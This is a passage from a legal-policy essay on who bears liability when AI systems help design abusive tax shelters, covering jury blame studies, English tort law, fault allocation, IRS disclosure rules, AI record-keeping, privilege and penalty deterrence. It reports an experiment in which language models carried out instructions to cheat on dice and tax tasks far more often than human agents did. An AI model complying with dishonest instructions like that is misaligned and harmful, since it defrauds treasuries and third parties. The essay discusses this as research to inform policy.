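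The gap was almost as large for a minor filing error. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame. Across the experiments, the human received 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI system. Participants saw the AI system as less free to choose, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and all the scenarios were about bank loans.

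*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a contrary result. In its first study, 50 participants read about a user who set a harmless goal and an AI system that chose a harmful way to reach it, which led to financial losses. Participants judged the AI system more severely than the user on every measure, including blame. On average, they rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at 38.

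These findings can both be right, because the loan scenarios left it unclear which teammate had erred, while the other story stated that the AI system had picked the harmful means. Blame seems to depend heavily on how someone describes the AI system's role. At a trial over the 40 letters, the firm's lawyers would describe a system that chose an abusive plan by itself, while the other side would describe a tool whose output a partner read, approved and sold.

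A court cannot make the AI system pay, however, so any blame jurors would have given it has to go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested where it goes by asking 199 US adults to act as jurors in two of four cases each. The cases included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a company's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one.

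The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the case of a leaked manuscript, three participants had all first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system, but their second answers were very different.

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | What happened to the AI system's 15 percent |
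|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user took all of it, and some of the company's share too |

In 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of that blame went to the victim, the user or both instead of the company. Simple rescaling explains part of this, as with participant B, but in 27 percent of the answers the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would explain. The AI system's maker may therefore benefit when a court removes the system from the list of possible culprits.

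### What people ask a machine to do

Delegating to a machine may also change how people behave before any harm occurs. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

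Participants were honest 95 percent of the time when they reported die rolls themselves, about 75 percent when they wrote a rule telling a machine what to report for each number, and about 50 percent when they chose examples for the machine to learn from. Others only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them cheat without specifying how, and just 15 percent of them chose full accuracy.

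In another experiment, participants earned money and owed 35 percent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Those who had a machine file for them told it to declare 83 percent of their income on average, compared with 85 percent for those who instructed a person. The human and machine agents differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the dice task. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. The findings about the dial do not depend on any language model, because the dial controlled a simple program.

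A partner who asks an AI system for the largest possible tax saving can leave the method to the system and never has to write down an abusive step. The system is also less likely than a junior colleague to object to such a step.

None of these experiments tested accountants, lawyers or judges. Participants in the dice task had only a few cents at stake and no professional licence at risk. Professional training might make people more careful, although it did not stop KPMG's partners from selling BLIPS. The findings about blame probably generalise better, because American jurors, like the participants, are members of the public. But jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another before deciding. A judge or disciplinary panel also has to give reasons, which should make it harder to blame a person simply because the other contributor was a machine.

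### What English law can do without a new statute

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement on how existing law would divide responsibility for harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

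Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for a wrong that another person commits. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the Taskforce concluded nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person and so cannot itself be liable. A firm can still be vicariously liable for a member of staff who uses the system carelessly. The rule therefore leaves a gap only when the AI system made an error and every human at the firm took proper care.

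Nguyen and colleagues set out an argument, without fully committing to it, for closing that gap in liability by treating the AI system like an employee. Otherwise, a company that replaces a worker with software would escape the liability it would have had for the worker's mistakes. The argument would rarely be needed to hold a firm liable for selling 40 copies of an abusive scheme, since someone there should have caught the flaw.

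English law already prevents gaps in responsibility for some activities through non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, repeats the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic AI system. If the system harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

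The Taskforce's examples are hospitals, employers and people whose work creates dangers on the highway, but not tax firms. A client who pays for a professional's own analysis has a reasonable argument for adding them. However, courts have kept the list short, and a legislature that wanted to add tax firms should do so by statute. The duty would also be owed to the client, so it would not directly help the treasury.

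The claimant must also prove causation, normally by showing that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. This is easy to show for the partner, because without the letters there would have been no sale. It is harder for a developer whose checking tool passed the plan, or for a junior colleague who also passed it, since the partner might have signed anyway. The principle of material contribution could help the claimant here. Where several parties each broke a duty and contributed to a single harm, a court may hold one of them liable for a material contribution even if that contribution was not necessary for the harm to occur. The Taskforce saw "no reason in principle" against applying this to AI.

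It also compared an AI system to a child, whose limited independence usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. The firm therefore gains little by arguing that the AI system chose the plan.

Contributory negligence lets a court reduce damages when claimants are partly at fault. The Taskforce, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says it "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm." One of its examples is a user who ignores an AI system's warnings. Similarly, a client who signed a statement that they expected a profit, without believing it, might lose part of the award.

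A professional could be negligent for *not* using AI. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the test, which is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it in that context. The Taskforce's example is a solicitor who does not suggest an AI tool for reviewing a large number of documents. The duty would at most concern tools for doing the client's work competently. It might one day require a partner to run an AI check for contradictions, but it does not require anyone to sell what the AI system proposes, though a firm might try to use it as an excuse for doing so. Mandagere lists failing to review an output before giving it to the client as a possible breach.

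### What the clients can sue for

Promoter penalties go to the government, so clients who want their money back have to sue the firm, as many users of failed tax shelters did. In *Denney v. Deutsche Bank* (2006), a US appeals court accepted a class of shelter clients that included people the IRS had not yet penalised.

If the IRS finds all 40 clients in the example, they lose a total of $34 million: $10 million in fees and $24 million in penalties. This excludes the tax itself, which they would have owed without the firm's advice. It also excludes interest, on which courts disagree because the clients had the use of the money in the meantime.

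The firm may reply that the clients were wrongdoers too. Under the rule of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), a court refuses to help one wrongdoer recover from another. Eckstein and Shapira discuss how this rule can block a company from suing the outside experts who should have kept it within the law. Courts attribute the managers' misconduct to the company, so the company counts as a wrongdoer itself.

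In tax shelter cases, the rule should not bar a claim by an honest client who relied on the firm's letter. The firm knew more, wrote the documents and made the sale, so the two were not equally at fault. The case is harder when the client knew that the scheme was a sham. Dismissing the claim lets the firm keep its fee, but allowing it gives a tax cheat a refund. Making the firm pay a penalty to the treasury avoids both outcomes.

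Private suits also address only part of the firm's conduct. If the IRS finds ten of the 40 clients, those ten lose $8.5 million, and the other 30 will probably stay silent.

### Splitting a $34 million loss

Suppose a court finds the developer 20 percent at fault for a $34 million loss, the firm 60 percent and the clients 20 percent. If the firm and the developer can both pay, the firm pays $20.4 million, the developer pays $6.8 million and the clients bear the remaining $6.8 million. The choice of liability rule matters when the clients cannot collect from the developer, perhaps because it is bankrupt or abroad.

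| Rule when the developer cannot be reached | Firm pays | Clients bear |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $20.4 million | $13.6 million |
| Reallocation: the others absorb the missing share in proportion to their fault | $25.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Joint liability: clients may collect the whole award from any liable defendant | $27.2 million | $6.8 million |
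| Traditional contributory negligence: any fault by the claimant defeats the claim | Nothing | $34 million |

Nguyen and colleagues found that when American statutes and courts reallocate an uncollectible share by fault, they almost always do so in proportion. In the example, the firm's 60 percent is three times the clients' 20 percent, so the firm takes three quarters of the developer's share. The last rule survives in only a few US states.

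Some states impose joint liability only on a defendant with most of the fault, commonly 51 percent or more, so a small shift in fault can greatly change what a defendant owes. At 60 percent, the firm pays $27.2 million. If its lawyers persuade the jury to move ten percentage points to the absent developer, the firm falls to 50 percent and pays $17 million, a saving of $10.2 million.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to land on one side of a threshold where payments change sharply. After explaining the rules, they showed participants a live calculation of what each party would pay. Participants rarely changed their findings enough to cross the threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than the rule or the money. This is somewhat reassuring about jurors, but the firm's lawyers will know exactly where the threshold is and may shape their arguments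 around it.

Shifting blame away from the AI system is also expensive, because each percentage point of responsibility is worth $340,000 in this case. A juror who reacted like participant C and added 15 points to the clients' share would cost them $5.1 million, even under joint liability.

Partly for this reason, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable. This suits the firm in the example, which chose the AI system and could have bought insurance or bargained with the developer more easily than its clients could. But it would be harsh on a minor contributor. Suppose an independent adviser was 5 percent at fault, the developer 75 percent and the clients 20 percent. The adviser would owe $1.7 million under proportionate liability and $27.2 million under joint liability. Joint liability is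 easier to defend for a firm that sells the plan to many clients than for someone who advised on one part of it.

### Whether the developer should pay at all

The developer's 20 percent share was an assumption, and a court might well set it at zero. According to Legal IT Insider, the Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. A specialist developer is more exposed to liability. In the Taskforce's example about medical scans, the developer of an application may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to detect them, and that the errors would cause harm.

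A company that sells software for checking tax opinions could meet that description, given agreement bias and the difficulty of spotting the flaw in a fluent argument. If the company's own tests showed that the software approved one in three flawed plans, and the company hid this from customers, a 20 percent share might be too small. If it published the failure rate and warned firms not to rely on the software alone, most of its share should pass to the firm that ignored the warning.

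Even a blameworthy developer may not owe the clients damages. English courts are slower to award damages for purely financial loss than for injury, and usually ask whether the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. That may be hard to show if the clients had never heard of the developer. The European Union's strict product liability rules will cover AI products released from 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a tax penalty.

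The firm could pay first and then claim the developer's $6.8 million share. Whether it succeeds will depend largely on the contract between them. If the software licence limits the developer's liability to a year's subscription of, say, $50,000, the firm will recover $50,000 and bear the other $6.75 million. A large firm that agreed to such a limit has little reason to object, but a sole practitioner who could only click "accept" has a better case for a statute that overrides it. Colorado took a step in this direction in 2026 with a law that divides responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their systems according to their relative fault, in discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions.

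Dividing liability can also leave every party with too little reason to take care. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* is about business deals in which several professionals each guard against misconduct and depend on one another's work. Suppose the developer could run a $200,000 test that would reduce the chance of the $34 million loss by two percentage points. The test would prevent an average of $680,000 in losses, so it is worth running. But a developer that always pays 20 percent of the loss would save only $136,000, which is less than the test costs, so it would skip the test.

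A negligence rule can correct this if a court can identify the missing precaution. The developer that skipped the test would be liable and a firm that took proper care would not, so the developer could face the whole loss instead of a fifth of it. Fixed shares are cheaper to administer, but they work better for a party with a large share. With a 60 percent share, the firm would save $408,000 from the same reduction in risk and would have good reason to pay for it.

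### The firm or the individual

How the firm's 60 percent is split between the firm and the partner usually matters little to the clients, because the firm is liable for both shares. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent. The court added the two figures, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint liability.

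The division matters more when the aim is to punish. A sanction on the firm reaches the people who set the fees, the bonuses and how many plans each partner had to review. It also does not require proof of what any one person knew. But the sanction may come years later, after the partner who earned the bonus has left, and fall on colleagues who had no part in the scheme.

A suspension or personal fine still affects the individual after a change of employer. But sanctioning a person requires stronger evidence than sanctioning a firm, as the prosecutions over KPMG's tax shelters showed, and it tempts the firm to blame one person and change nothing else. The firm should therefore pay by default, and a regulator should add personal sanctions for people who understood the strategy's flaw, ignored clear warnings or designed the process so that nobody could object. A head of tax who fired a checker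 for rejecting too many plans may deserve a heavier sanction than the partner who signed.

### The junior reviewer

Suppose a second-year accountant reviewed the AI system's plan before it reached the partner, and the software had only an "approve" button and a comment box that nobody read.

A drone experiment suggests how such a person might see the job. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each participant with six, four, two or only one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the system's developer any more responsible. Having two options instead of six made no measurable difference to how responsible participants felt.

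People who feel less responsible are not necessarily less responsible. But Faas and colleagues point out that moral responsibility usually requires that a person's actions contributed to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. Their participants could technically reject every option, just as the accountant could refuse to press the button, but being able to refuse gives a person little choice if refusing changes nothing.

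The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers take a similar approach. A junior lawyer who follows orders is still responsible for misconduct, but does not break the rules by accepting a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Under such a test, the accountant could accept a partner's view on a disputed point of law, but could not use that view to excuse approving a transaction after finding that an important document was false.

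Mark Watson of KPMG had a weaker defence. He could have said that he deferred to senior colleagues on the legal theory of BLIPS, but he had worked out for himself how unlikely a profit was. His seniority and his decision to release the product also count against him. His months of objections count in his favour, and a disciplinary body that ignored them would discourage other reviewers from objecting.

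Firms sometimes appoint an official critic to avoid this problem. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group treated the role as an exercise. They argue that dissent needs "protected channels, standing, and real capacity to affect decisions". If an accounting firm requires a written answer to the main objection before the first sale, it could have a named senior partner sign that answer. If the partner overrules the reviewer, responsibility for going ahead should also move to the partner.

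## Requiring disclosure and keeping records of the AI system's part

A court can divide responsibility for the 40 letters only after someone discovers them. KPMG never registered its products with the IRS, and one of its partners argued that the penalties for not registering were small compared with the fees. Congress replaced those penalties in 2004, and US advisers and their clients must now disclose several types of deal. But a new scheme may not fit any of those types, and the disclosure rules do not require a firm to record what an AI system contributed or who decided to sell the system's idea.

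### The US disclosure duties

The duties apply only to reportable transactions. The IRS's *Abusive tax shelters and transactions* describes five kinds:

- **Listed transactions** are the same as, or substantially similar to, a deal that the IRS has identified as tax avoidance.
- **Transactions of interest** are deals that the IRS suspects but does not yet know enough about to list.
- **Confidential transactions** come with a promise of secrecy and a minimum fee for the adviser.
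- **Transactions with contractual protection** give the client a refund of fees if the tax benefit fails.
- **Loss transactions** produce certain large losses, generally at least $2 million in one year for an individual.

An adviser who helps to organise, sell or carry out such a deal, and earns more than a set amount from it, is a "material advisor". The highest threshold is $250,000, so the firm with $10 million in fees would qualify. According to the IRS's *Material Advisor and Reportable Transactions Penalties* (2022), the firm must file a disclosure, Form 8918, by the end of the month after the quarter in which it became a material advisor. If it became one on 10 January, the form would be due on 30 April, and the firm might have sold the scheme to all 40 clients by then.

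The firm must also keep a list of its clients for seven years and give it to the IRS on request. The Treasury regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Material advisors of reportable transactions must keep lists of advisees, etc*, requires the list to include each client's name and taxpayer number, the tax result the client expects, and any opinions or other important written analysis that the firm showed to clients. The firm must add the date and the amount invested if it knows them. This list is probably the most valuable part of the system, because the IRS could find all 40 clients and the $120 million with a single request.

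Each client has a separate duty to attach Form 8886 to the tax return. If the IRS lists a deal after a client has filed and can still assess tax for that year, the client generally has 90 days to disclose it, so the IRS can learn of sales made before the listing.

The penalties for not disclosing a deal depend heavily on whether the IRS has listed it. The table applies the rates in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code* and the IRS manual to the example, assuming all the clients are individuals.

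| Failure | Reportable but not listed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not file Form 8918 | $50,000 | $5 million, or $7.5 million if intentional |
| Firm does not hand over its client list | $10,000 a day after 20 business days | The same |
| Client does not file Form 8886 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

For an unlisted deal, the firm's penalty for not filing is 0.5 percent of its fees. The client's penalty is also small compared with a $3 million tax saving, although it applies even if the deal is lawful. The indirect effects are worse for clients. Failing to disclose raises the penalty on the unpaid tax from 20 to 30 percent, or from $600,000 to $900,000 in the example, and removes the defence of reasonable cause. If the deal is listed, the IRS also gets extra time to assess the tax.

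Cost is a poor excuse for not disclosing. The IRS's *Supporting Statement* estimates that Form 8918 takes about 16.5 hours, which would cost $16,500 at $1,000 an hour.

### How well authorities use what they receive

Disclosure helps only if someone reads it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2011 that the IRS could not be sure its tax shelter office had received every disclosure it should have, and did not check whether all the disclosures were complete. In *IRS Should Improve Its Procedures Processing Section 6707A Penalty Cases*, the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reviewed 114 penalties for failing to disclose and found many files incomplete or short of evidence. The IRS manual now provides for annual reviews of both forms, so the agency may have fixed some of these problems. But Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, writes in Bloomberg Government's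 *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026) that the agency has lost tens of thousands of employees while the market for abusive shelters is booming.

The UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS) began in 2004 and relies on general warning signs called hallmarks. One hallmark is that a promoter could charge a premium fee because of the tax advantage. The firm's $250,000 fee would probably meet that test, even if HMRC had never seen the scheme. The European Union's version, DAC6, also uses hallmarks. It covers only cross-border arrangements, but it applies to plans made for a single client as well as plans ready for resale.

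Official evaluations of both regimes are mixed. The UK's National Audit Office concluded in 2012 that DOTAS had changed the kinds of schemes on the market but had done little to reduce the use of highly contrived ones. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that national authorities did too little to check the quality of DAC6 reports and made little use of them. It also found some countries' penalties too low to deter large companies. Hallmarks can therefore bring in reports of unfamiliar schemes, but authorities still need staff to investigate them.

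### Schemes that match no listed type

The firm's scheme may be a loss transaction even if it is new and the firm does not promise refunds or demand secrecy. At a 20 percent tax rate, a client who saves $3 million in tax needs a loss of about $15 million, far above the $2 million threshold. But some shelters create no loss, such as KPMG's SC2, which moved income to a tax-exempt pension fund. An adviser could ask an AI system for plans of that kind and legally avoid the US disclosure rules.

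Giving each client a slightly different version is a weaker way to avoid disclosure. Under the IRS instructions for Form 8886, a deal is "substantially similar" to a listed one if it should produce a comparable kind of tax result and if either its facts or the tax strategy behind it resemble those of the listed deal. Forty versions with different dates, currencies and company names would therefore still count as one scheme. A favourable opinion letter does not change this.

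The trust-fund straddle that o1-preview proposed is a harder case. The IRS listed one type of common trust fund straddle in 2003. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave the model the law, facts and goal behind a known strategy using such funds and straddles, and judged that its answer differed substantially from the closest strategy they could find. The IRS could reply that both plans use the same kind of fund and the same pair of bets to give the taxpayer a loss without the matching gain. The firm and the IRS would each have a respectable argument about whether the firm should be penalised for not disclosing the plan.

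A model can write a variant of a tax scheme in minutes, but the IRS needs much longer to list a new scheme. Its dispute over micro-captives has lasted more than a decade. A micro-captive is a small insurance company that business owners set up to insure their own business, and it can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. Abusive versions lack many features of real insurance.

| Date | Event |
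|---|---|
| 2015 | The IRS includes these insurers in its yearly list of tax scams |
| 2016 | An IRS notice makes some of the deals transactions of interest |
| April 2023 | After courts rule that such notices need public comment first, the IRS proposes regulations |
| 2025 | The IRS issues the final rules, which list some of the deals |
| April 2026 | A federal judge in Texas strikes down the listing |
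| June 2026 | The IRS appeals, after the companies that sued had appealed against the rest of the ruling |

The Texas judge, Lee Rosenthal, let the IRS keep treating the deals as transactions of interest, according to Accounting Today's *Court rules micro-captives not listed transactions*. But she held that a listed transaction must actually avoid tax, not just have the potential to. Current Federal Tax Developments' *U.S. District Court Splits Its Ruling on Micro-Captive Disclosure Mandates* explains that the IRS had to show that, more than half the time, the arrangements were not really insurance. The law is unsettled because a federal court in Tennessee upheld the same regulations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*. The IRS can still list deals by regulation, and it did so with certain charitable trusts in July 2026,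 according to Cohn's (2026) *IRS rules label CRATs listed transactions*.

If other courts follow the Texas ruling, the IRS will find it hard to list a scheme that an AI system devised recently, because there will be few completed deals to use as evidence. It could call the scheme a transaction of interest, but it accepts that this also requires public comment, and the firm's penalty for not reporting the scheme would then be only $50,000.

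Congress could reduce the problem by adopting a hallmark like the UK's. For example, it could require disclosure of any plan that a firm sells to five or more clients mainly for its tax savings, whether or not the IRS has seen it before. This would cover the firm in the example from its fifth sale. Firms would also have to report some harmless plans, so Congress would need to set a minimum tax saving for disclosure and exempt ordinary products such as pensions.

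Even a broad rule of this kind would miss the 40 taxpayers who each get the scheme from a general chatbot. The AI company's $800 in subscription fees is below the lowest material advisor threshold of $10,000, so only the taxpayers could have a duty to disclose.

### What the firm's record should contain

A disclosure form can show that a scheme exists, but a court also needs to know who understood it and who chose to sell it. The client-list rule covers only documents the firm showed to clients or their representatives. It also lets the firm discard earlier drafts if the final version contains everything important. The rule would require KPMG to keep its opinion letters on BLIPS, but not Mark Watson's emails objecting to BLIPS.

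A legislature or professional body could require a fuller record for plans that a firm sells to several clients. The client-list rule already requires the first item in the table, and the others are proposals.

| Record | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and analysis shown to clients | What the firm told buyers | Law, for reportable transactions |
| Prompts and the AI system's full answers | Whether someone asked for an aggressive plan | Proposal |
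| Model version and settings | Whether the firm used a tool with known weaknesses | Proposal |
| Rejected plans, with reasons | Whether the firm kept choosing the largest saving | Proposal |
| The reviewer's reasons and the answer to the main objection | What the reviewer understood before the first sale | Proposal |
| The name of the person who approved marketing | Who made the decision to sell | Proposal |

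The firm should save the answers as well as the prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next day and the developer may later withdraw the model. Blair-Stanek and colleagues reported the exact dated version of most of the models they tested, and the reasoning settings they chose for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. A firm could save these details automatically.

Rejected plans matter because they show how the firm made its choice. If an employee generated 60 plans and chose the one with the largest saving, that plan alone would look like the AI system's only suggestion. The other 59 would show that the employee had selected it from many. At 1,000 words each, all 60 plans would total 60,000 words, which costs almost nothing to store.

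The person who approves marketing should also have to write down their own conclusion about whether the plan is lawful. At KPMG, Larry DeLap approved BLIPS but would not tell investigators that he had ever personally concluded it was lawful. A record of only his name and the approval date would not have shown whether he had.

These files would contain sensitive client information, so the firm would need to protect them and eventually delete them. Keeping them for seven years, the period for client lists, is a sensible starting point. An adviser who helps a shopkeeper with an ordinary deduction should need only a normal client file.

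### Whether privilege would keep the record secret

A firm might refuse to hand over its AI records by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made for legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether the privilege covers a client's own conversations with a public chatbot. This was apparently the first US ruling on the question.

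Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, but admitted they had not told him to use Claude.

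Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but the judge decided against him because he had acted on his own initiative. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product doctrine, which protects work that lawyers prepare for litigation, did not apply either, because the lawyers had not asked anyone to prepare the documents.

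Privilege can extend to people who help a lawyer advise a client, such as the accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). One could argue that an AI system can never fill this role. Rakoff quoted the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

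But Rakoff did not rule out protection for AI tools, writing that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) also rejects the claim that using AI on a legal matter automatically waives privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* cites another ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, that protected AI-assisted work product. Robbins's argument is persuasive when a client treats a chatbot as an adviser, but less so when a lawyer uses a confidential system as a drafting tool, because the trusting relationship is then between the client and the lawyer.

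The firm in the example would have a weak claim. Its partner is an accountant, and the limited privilege for accountants' tax advice does not apply in criminal cases or to written communications that promote a tax shelter. The firm would also have difficulty getting work product protection, because someone who asks an AI system for ways to reduce a client's tax is not usually preparing for a lawsuit. A law firm advising one client would have a better claim. However, US courts generally do not let a party rely on the quality of its legal advice while keeping that advice secret, so a firm that wanted to prove it had reviewed the plan carefully would probably have to produce the review.

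Under the client-list regulation, advisers must keep the required documents even if someone claims that they are privileged. A rule on AI records could handle privilege disputes in the same way, so that the evidence would still exist when a court decided who could see it.

### Whether firms would write less down

A duty to keep records might discourage people from creating them. Deutsche Bank's tax department asked colleagues not to create an audit trail about the bank's tax affairs. A partner who expects a regulator to read the firm's prompts could type bland ones at work and test aggressive ideas on a personal account.

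AI systems can make it harder to hide their part in a decision, because many can save every conversation automatically. A firm that wants no record then has to switch off the log or delete it, and either decision can itself be evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is already a crime in the US. A routine policy of deleting logs after 30 days, adopted long before any investigation, is much harder to punish unless a specific rule requires the firm to keep them.

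Legislators could give firms a reason to keep records by combining the record requirement with a presumption of knowledge. A firm that had not kept the prompts and the reviewer's reasons would then struggle to prove that it had reviewed the plan properly. The record should also help people who raise objections. Reviewers and firms would both have a reason to put their views in writing if a written objection protected the reviewer and a good written answer protected the firm.

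Some conversations would still move to the phone. DeLap said Watson gave clearer support for BLIPS in a call, which Watson denied. Requiring the reviewer to sign a written conclusion before the firm began selling would have prevented that dispute, but it could not have recorded the pressure on Watson beforehand.

### Finding the scheme before a client buys it

Disclosure rules depend on sellers to come forward. Two groups of researchers have proposed that governments search for loopholes themselves, though these proposals are not law.

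Blair-Stanek and colleagues want tax agencies to use language models to find tax strategies and shut them down. Some models would propose strategies and others would critique them, so that agency staff would see only those that deserved action. The team has shared all 36 of its test strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to avoid tax.

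They write that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government more than $600 billion a year. This overstates the problem they are trying to solve, because the figure matches the IRS's estimate of all unpaid tax, including unreported income and unpaid bills. But an agency would not need to save much to justify the cost. If specialists spent nine hours on each of 1,000 proposals, the total would be 9,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. At $1,000 an hour, that would cost $9 million, far less than the $120 million lost in the example.

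Agreement bias would also do less damage at an agency than at an accounting firm, because a wrongly approved scheme wastes some hours of the agency's staff time, while the firm may sell it to 40 people. The search would still miss a large group of shelters, those that depend on uncertain valuations. Blair-Stanek and colleagues left these out because their weakness is not in the wording of the law. Werfel describes one such shelter that promised a $250,000 charitable deduction for a $50,000 investment in digital technology, supposedly worth five times its cost.

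Fratrič and colleagues take a different approach, using a formal model of the law:

1. People translate selected tax and company laws into rules that a computer can apply.
2. The program starts with a US company that owns a patent, and tries different ways of creating foreign subsidiaries and licensing the patent to them.
3. It calculates the after-tax profit of each arrangement that earns revenue in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland.
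4. It looks for sudden jumps in profit. The underlying business is the same in every case, so a jump points to a difference in tax treatment.
5. It checks which laws appear unusually often in the most profitable arrangements, and works out what those arrangements have in common.

The prototype recovered the main structure of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. In the version it found, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. The test was easier than a real search because the researchers already knew the loophole and chose the laws to include. The language models they tried were also not good enough at translating law into code. Newer models may do better, since GPT-6 has turned tax forms into a working program, but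 a form leaves much less room for interpretation than a statute.

Both methods would be most useful before a bill becomes law, when legislators can still change the wording and nobody has relied on it. Fratrič and colleagues suggest evaluating every new law publicly. That would let outsiders check the results, but publishing a loophole before anyone has closed it would also show promoters how to exploit it. It would be safer to give the findings to the legislature first and publish them once it has acted or a fixed period has passed.

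When someone finds a loophole in a law already in force, the IRS cannot rewrite the statute to close it, and under the Texas ruling it might be unable to list a scheme that nobody has used yet. But it could publish a warning that explains why it considers the scheme abusive. A partner who then signed an opinion letter would find it much harder to deny having reason to know that the scheme might fail.

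## Setting penalties that deter

In May 1998 Gregg Ritchie, a tax specialist at KPMG, advised the firm not to register OPIS with the IRS as a tax shelter, even assuming that the law required registration. In his memo, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published, he put the penalty for not registering at no more than $14,000 for each $100,000 in fees. On an average sale, KPMG would earn $360,000 and risk $31,000 in penalties.

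Ritchie thought the real cost might be even lower, because Presidio would also have had to register and KPMG might pay only half the penalty. The IRS could also waive the penalty if KPMG had reasonable cause, and it did not seem interested in enforcing the rule. As far as Ritchie knew, no competitor registered the products it sold to individuals, so registering would put KPMG at a severe disadvantage. Larry DeLap, who later approved BLIPS, recommended registering OPIS, but the head of the tax practice overruled him.

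KPMG completed 79 OPIS deals for about $28 million in fees. Even if the IRS had caught every deal, penalties of $31,000 each would have totaled about $2.4 million, or 9 percent of the fees.

### What a promoter can expect to pay

Ritchie's argument fits a simple formula. Suppose a promoter earns fees of F, the penalty is a share s of those fees, and p is the chance that the promoter has to pay it. The average penalty is then psF, and the promoter can expect to keep:

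F − psF = F(1 − ps)

Before the promoter's costs, the expected gain is positive whenever ps is below 1, so the penalty must be at least 1/p times the fees to remove it.

In the example of the firm with 40 clients, F is $10 million and the current US penalty makes s equal to 0.5. If p is 0.2, the firm expects to pay $1 million and keep $9 million. The penalty would have to be five times the fees, or $50 million, to deter the firm on its own.

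| Penalty | Firm pays if caught | Average cost at a 20% chance | Chance of being caught that would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of fees, as in Ritchie's memo | $0.9 million | $0.2 million | None is high enough |
| Half the fees (US) | $5 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
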